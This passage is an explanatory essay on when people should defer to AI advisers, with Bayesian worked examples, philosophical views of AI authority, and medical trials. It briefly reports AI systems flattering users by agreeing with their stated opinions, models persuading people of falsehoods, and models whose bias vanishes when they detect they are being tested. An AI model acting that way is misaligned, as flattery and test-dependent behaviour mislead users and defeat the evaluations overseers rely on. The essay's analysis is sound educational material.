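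Researchers could test this by having AI systems choose the most convincing sound and misleading arguments in a field, then asking specialists in that field to judge them. But the researchers would have to know which conclusions were true, and on the most important disputed questions nobody does. Forecasting questions, which Liu and colleagues included in their quiz, partly solve this problem because AI systems can argue both sides before the answer is known, and researchers can score the listeners later. This works for questions that will be settled soon, such as who wins an election next spring, but not for whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

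## Whether to defer to an AI adviser

The same AI system can answer questions very accurately and, when told to, argue very persuasively for a falsehood. Its accuracy seems to be a reason to defer to it, but its persuasiveness seems to be a reason not to. More people now face this conflict because, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, language models often replace search engines and give both personal and highly specialised advice.

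### Verdicts and arguments

Much of the conflict disappears if the user separates the system's answer from its argument for that answer. Suppose a system has been right on 95% of yes-or-no questions of a certain kind. Its answer to another such question has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, so it should make someone who was undecided 95% sure, even if she doesn't know how the system reached it.

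If she is a novice, its argument should hardly change her credence further. The system could have written something almost as convincing for the wrong answer, so her failure to find a flaw might have a ratio of 1.06, as in the chronology example. The verdict and the argument together have a ratio of about 20, so she is still about 95% sure. She can therefore consistently defer to the verdict and refuse to be moved by the argument.

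But this works only if the system is giving its own verdict. In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers assigned the system a side to argue, so its record of answering questions is no evidence that the side is right. Someone who types "make the case that the chronology is wrong" knows she has asked for an argument, but someone who reads an AI-written article or chats with a shop's AI assistant may not know what instructions the system received. Unless she can find out, she should treat what it writes as an argument rather than a verdict.

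### Whether a machine can be an authority

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be an authority. On the usual definition, an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice. If language models have no beliefs, they can't know anything. Rico Hauswald responded in 2025 by changing the definition. Mizrahi (2025) explains in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that Hauswald thinks people defer to a model when they take its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to believe them.

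Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on its age, because the rings are a reliable sign too. Mizrahi objects that language models don't deserve the respect people owe an authority if they are "bullshit machines", roughly ones that produce statements without regard for truth. He adds that an authority must be able to take responsibility for what it says.

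Hauswald replied in early 2026 in the journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, with an article whose title asks why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". The question is fair, since a thermometer is reliable without any regard for truth. But developers train language models partly on which answers people prefer, so the models, unlike thermometers, are partly adjusted to please their users. Mizrahi's first objection therefore gives users a reason to ask for a model's record before they rely on it, but not to ignore a good record.

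His point about responsibility matters most when the adviser has no track record. A doctor can lose her licence for reckless advice, which gives her patients some reason to trust her even if they know nothing about her past cases. A model has no licence, though a court may be able to punish the company that sells it.

*Experts or Authorities* (2024) denies that high accuracy can give an AI system genuine expertise. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to a similar argument by Boisseau. They say that people who compare AI with experts needn't claim that it is an expert, only that it can be a source of authority and trust.

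Users can mostly leave this dispute to philosophers. Bell suggests treating an AI system like a human witness unless some difference between them affects the question, and lists differences that could matter, including that someone may have hacked the system. To choose between two AI systems, users can ask the questions Goldman recommends for choosing between two experts, such as how often each has been right and what might bias it. Instead of an expert's financial interests, they might look for gaps in a system's training data.

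### Lange's four conditions

Lange thinks some AI systems may be what he calls artificial epistemic authorities, because they judge certain questions better than their users do. One might then adopt AI preemptionism, the view that the system's output should replace the user's own reasons. This has the same appeal as deferring to human authorities, and Lange adds that machines don't get tired or work under social or economic pressure. However, the companies that train them do face such pressure.

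He rejects AI preemptionism because he thinks three familiar objections to preemption apply even more strongly to AI. The simplest is that an authority may have missed something the user knows. If an AI system has an excellent record and the user can't see how it works, she may assume it has already considered her reasons.

Deference can also keep people in false beliefs when they trust the wrong authorities, as in the case of the woman whose community believes that doctors use vaccines to harm people. An AI system can shape what its users read without their noticing. Lange also thinks it lacks the warning signs a human expert might show, such as hesitation or self-doubt.

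His remaining objection is that people who set aside their own reasons may have nothing to replace them with. For example, a doctor who follows an AI diagnosis without knowing which features of the case mattered has given up her own medical reasoning without gaining any other.

These last two objections apply more to a program that labels X-rays than to a chatbot, which can express doubt and will give reasons when asked. But expressing doubt is useful only if the chatbot does it more often when it is wrong. If it sounds hesitant in 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, its hesitation doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

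Lange proposes that people should defer to a qualifying system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

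He calls this a total evidence view, but the rule involves little weighing of evidence. If none of the four conditions applies, the user defers, much as Grundmann would advise. Grundmann also allows for missing evidence and for signs that an authority is unreliable, so the two views will usually lead to the same decision.

The bigger problem is that a novice may not be able to tell when the conditions apply. Suppose a woman photographs a mole, and an app classifies it as harmless. She may not know whether the developers tested the app on skin like hers, and she can't detect a pattern of errors from one photograph. She knows that the mole changed colour last month and that her grandmother died of skin cancer, but she may not realise that either fact matters. Disagreement is easier to discover, since she can ask a dermatologist. To judge the other conditions, she needs some of the expertise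 she hoped the app would supply. This problem is close to Ritola's objection to Huemer.

Other people can do much of this work for her. A regulator could publish how often the app fails for each kind of patient. Its developers could make it reject photographs unlike those it was tested on and require a family history before giving an answer. Lange says a qualifying system must let users detect when a condition applies. He concludes that few current systems will easily qualify, and that narrow medical-imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come closest.

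A general chatbot answers questions on nearly anything, so a good record on one subject may not carry over to another. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, a systematic review of 30 studies, found that the best model's accuracy in making the main diagnosis ranged from 25% to 97.8%. Performance was generally high on eye diseases, but we can't infer much from that alone about how well a chatbot will diagnose a rash.

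Even capable users may withhold deference too often. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. A doctor rejects 5% of its right answers, and replaces 30% of its wrong answers with the right ones. Her accuracy is:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885

She would have done better to accept every answer. To improve on the system, she would have to correct its wrong answers more than nine times as often as she rejected its right ones. Lange suggests it is safer to give the system the reason it may have missed and ask for an updated answer.

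### What doctors do with AI advice

Several randomised trials have compared doctors with and without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024, in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. *From Tool to Teammate* reports another, with 70 clinicians.

| Participants | Usual resources | With AI | AI alone |
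|---|---|---|---|
| 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 16 points above the doctors without AI |
| 70 clinicians | 75% | 85% (AI gave its opinion first) or 82% (clinician went first) | 90% |

The percentages in the first row are scores for diagnostic reasoning, and those in the second are for accuracy, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

The 50 doctors gained almost nothing from a system that did much better than them, and the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. They may have overruled it too often, like the clinicians who could see the formula for brain damage. Or they may have asked it narrow questions, while the researchers who tested it alone presumably gave it each case in full.

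In the later trial, which was more structured, the clinician and a customised version of GPT each assessed the case independently. The system then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on both. This raised clinicians' accuracy by 7 to 10 points over the usual resources. Their scores weren't significantly below the system's own 90%, so the trial doesn't show that they would have done better by copying it. But it also gives no evidence that they improved on the system's answers.

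Lange worries that experts who always defer will lose their skills, and thinks his account helps because they have to watch for exceptions. But experts get practice in diagnosis by making their own before seeing the system's answer, not by checking that a case falls within the system's validated area. In this trial, diagnosing first was only about three points less accurate than seeing the answer first, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

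Novices can gain much more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed diseases of the joints and immune system. Those with a language model chose the right main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, an uncommon disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right, while none of the others were. Most of those with the model were therefore probably deferring to its answer.

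Deferring worked there, but the same habit would have misled them if the model had been wrong, as Claude misled people in Liu and colleagues' quiz. The benefit in the medical trials therefore depends on the AI being right in most of the cases the researchers chose. The AI may also do better on written cases than it would in practice, because someone has already decided which facts to include, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to find out which questions to ask.

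It is too early to say how much AI helps doctors in general. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence from realistic settings as limited and mixed. How a system presents its advice may explain part of the variation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology, physicians shown a standard answer were 5 points more accurate than those without AI, and those shown a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither gain was statistically clear, but the format of the advice had a large effect overall.

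Löschke (2025) argues in *Credible LLMs* that AI advisers should be credible providers of reasons as well as reliable sources of information. That makes sense for a radiologist, who can compare an AI's explanation with the image. But a more convincing explanation may make a novice, who can't check it that way, more confident in the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong.

### A surprising moral claim

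Suppose an AI system has answered thousands of questions about medicine, law and near-future events, and been right 95% of the time. A woman asks it how politics could be fairer to the young. It answers that people over 75 should lose the vote, and gives an argument she can't find a flaw in. Before she asked, she thought there was a 5% chance that this claim was right.

Under refusal, she should stay at 5%. Under preemption, she should adopt the system's view if it is an authority on the question. Under Lange's account, she should not defer to the system, because nobody has validated it on questions like this. Huemer would have her ignore the argument and follow the experts, if they agree with one another.

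Even if the system's record carried over completely, a likelihood ratio of 19 would raise her credence only from 5% to 50%. Philosophers who write about authority make a similar point with the example of a doctor who has always given sound advice but then tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should conclude that something has gone wrong with the doctor.

An AI adviser's record on questions with checkable answers probably doesn't carry over completely to moral questions, because of how developers train these systems. When people can check an answer, developers can reward the system for being right. On a moral question, they can usually reward it only for answers that people approve of or find convincing. A system trained in both ways could give accurate medical answers but moral answers that are merely persuasive, and people couldn't tell this from its medical record.

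Suppose she thinks there is one chance in five that the record carries over, and that otherwise the verdict is no better than a coin toss. The system would then endorse the claim 59% of the time if it were true (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) and 41% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 1.4, so her credence should rise from 5% to 7%. Even 7% may be too high, because she asked an open question. The system could have proposed many other reforms, and it may have chosen this one because it could defend it well.

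She can get more from the answer by judging its parts separately. The argument may include a prediction that governments would spend more on schools if only younger people voted. If the system has a good record of predicting what happens after countries change their laws, she should take that prediction seriously. But the conclusion also depends on how much equal citizenship is worth compared with better schools, which she can't learn from the system's record of accurate predictions.

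Such caution could also protect old moral errors, as it could have done with slavery. She can partly address this by testing the system's moral judgement, even without knowing the right answers. She could describe the same cases in a different order or in different words and see whether its verdicts change. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study did badly on a similar test. If the system does badly too, she has good reason to give its moral verdicts little weight. If it does well, its verdicts are stable but could still be consistently wrong. She can also discuss the argument with people over 75, and with others who don't share her politics, without first raising her credence in its conclusion.

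### Safeguards for users

A user can test a system on questions whose answers she already knows. A score of 20 out of 20 is encouraging, but a system that is right only 86% of the time would get that score on about one test in 20. The questions should resemble the ones she wants to ask, and their answers shouldn't be easy to find online, because the system may have learned them in training.

Tests of an AI system can also mislead if it behaves differently while being tested. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, found that leading models rated an argument lower when it was attributed to someone who wouldn't be expected to hold that view. The effect collapsed when the models detected systematic testing. Someone who asks an AI system to assess an argument should therefore remove the author's name and ask ordinary questions rather than set an obvious test.

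Another risk is flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy. It includes agreeing with a user's view because she holds it, whether or not it is right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time when the user hasn't given her opinion. Once she gives it, the adviser agrees with her on 30% of questions regardless of whether she is right, and answers the rest as before.

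| | Adviser agrees | Adviser disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Her opinion is right | 93% | 7% |
| Her opinion is wrong | 37% | 63% |

The adviser's agreement now has a likelihood ratio of 0.93/0.37, or about 2.5, instead of 9. If she was undecided before she asked, she should now be about 72% sure rather than 90%. But the likelihood ratio for its disagreement is still 9 (0.63/0.07). So she should worry more about flattery when the adviser agrees with her than when it disagrees.

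The simplest precaution is to ask before she gives her own opinion. She can also ask in two separate conversations, saying in one that she believes the claim and in the other that she doubts it. If the system agrees with her both times, she has learned nothing about the claim. Lange's suggestion of giving the system a reason it missed has the same problem, because the system may change its answer just to agree with her. She can reduce this risk by presenting the reason in a new conversation as one of the facts, without saying which answer it favours.

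Asking an AI adviser for the opposing case has a more limited use. If it argues both sides equally well, a novice learns only not to rely on its arguments, as Alexander did from rival theories of the Flood. An expert may learn more, because she can recognise flaws that the opposing case may expose.

Separately built systems can provide a second opinion, but they may have learned the same mistakes from the same books and websites. Suppose two systems are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong in only about 1% of the cases where they agree. But if half of each system's errors come from a source they share, they will be wrong in about 6% of those cases. Adding a third system with the same shared source wouldn't help, because all three would be wrong in about 6% of the cases where they agreed. She would do better to ask a person who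 has evidence the systems lack, such as a doctor who can examine her. If two good systems disagree, then on Lange's account she should withhold deference until she knows more.

Before doing something irreversible, she can wait. Suppose an AI adviser has made her 70% sure that she should sell the family farm. Selling will make her better off by one unit a year for the next 20 years if it is right, and worse off by the same amount if it is wrong. Selling now is worth 8 units on average (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20). If she waits a year and learns nothing, selling is worth 7.6 (0.7 × 19 − 0.3 × 19). If she learns during the year which choice is right, she will sell only if she should, and waiting is worth 13.3 (0.7 × 19). She should therefore wait if she has more than about a 7% chance of learning which choice is right.

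Waiting also gives the effect of a persuasive conversation time to fade, as most of it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and gives her time to show the argument to someone competent. But waiting can be harmful when the problem is urgent. A patient with severe chest pain shouldn't spend a week collecting second opinions, and if a reliable system's advice is to call an ambulance, she should call one.
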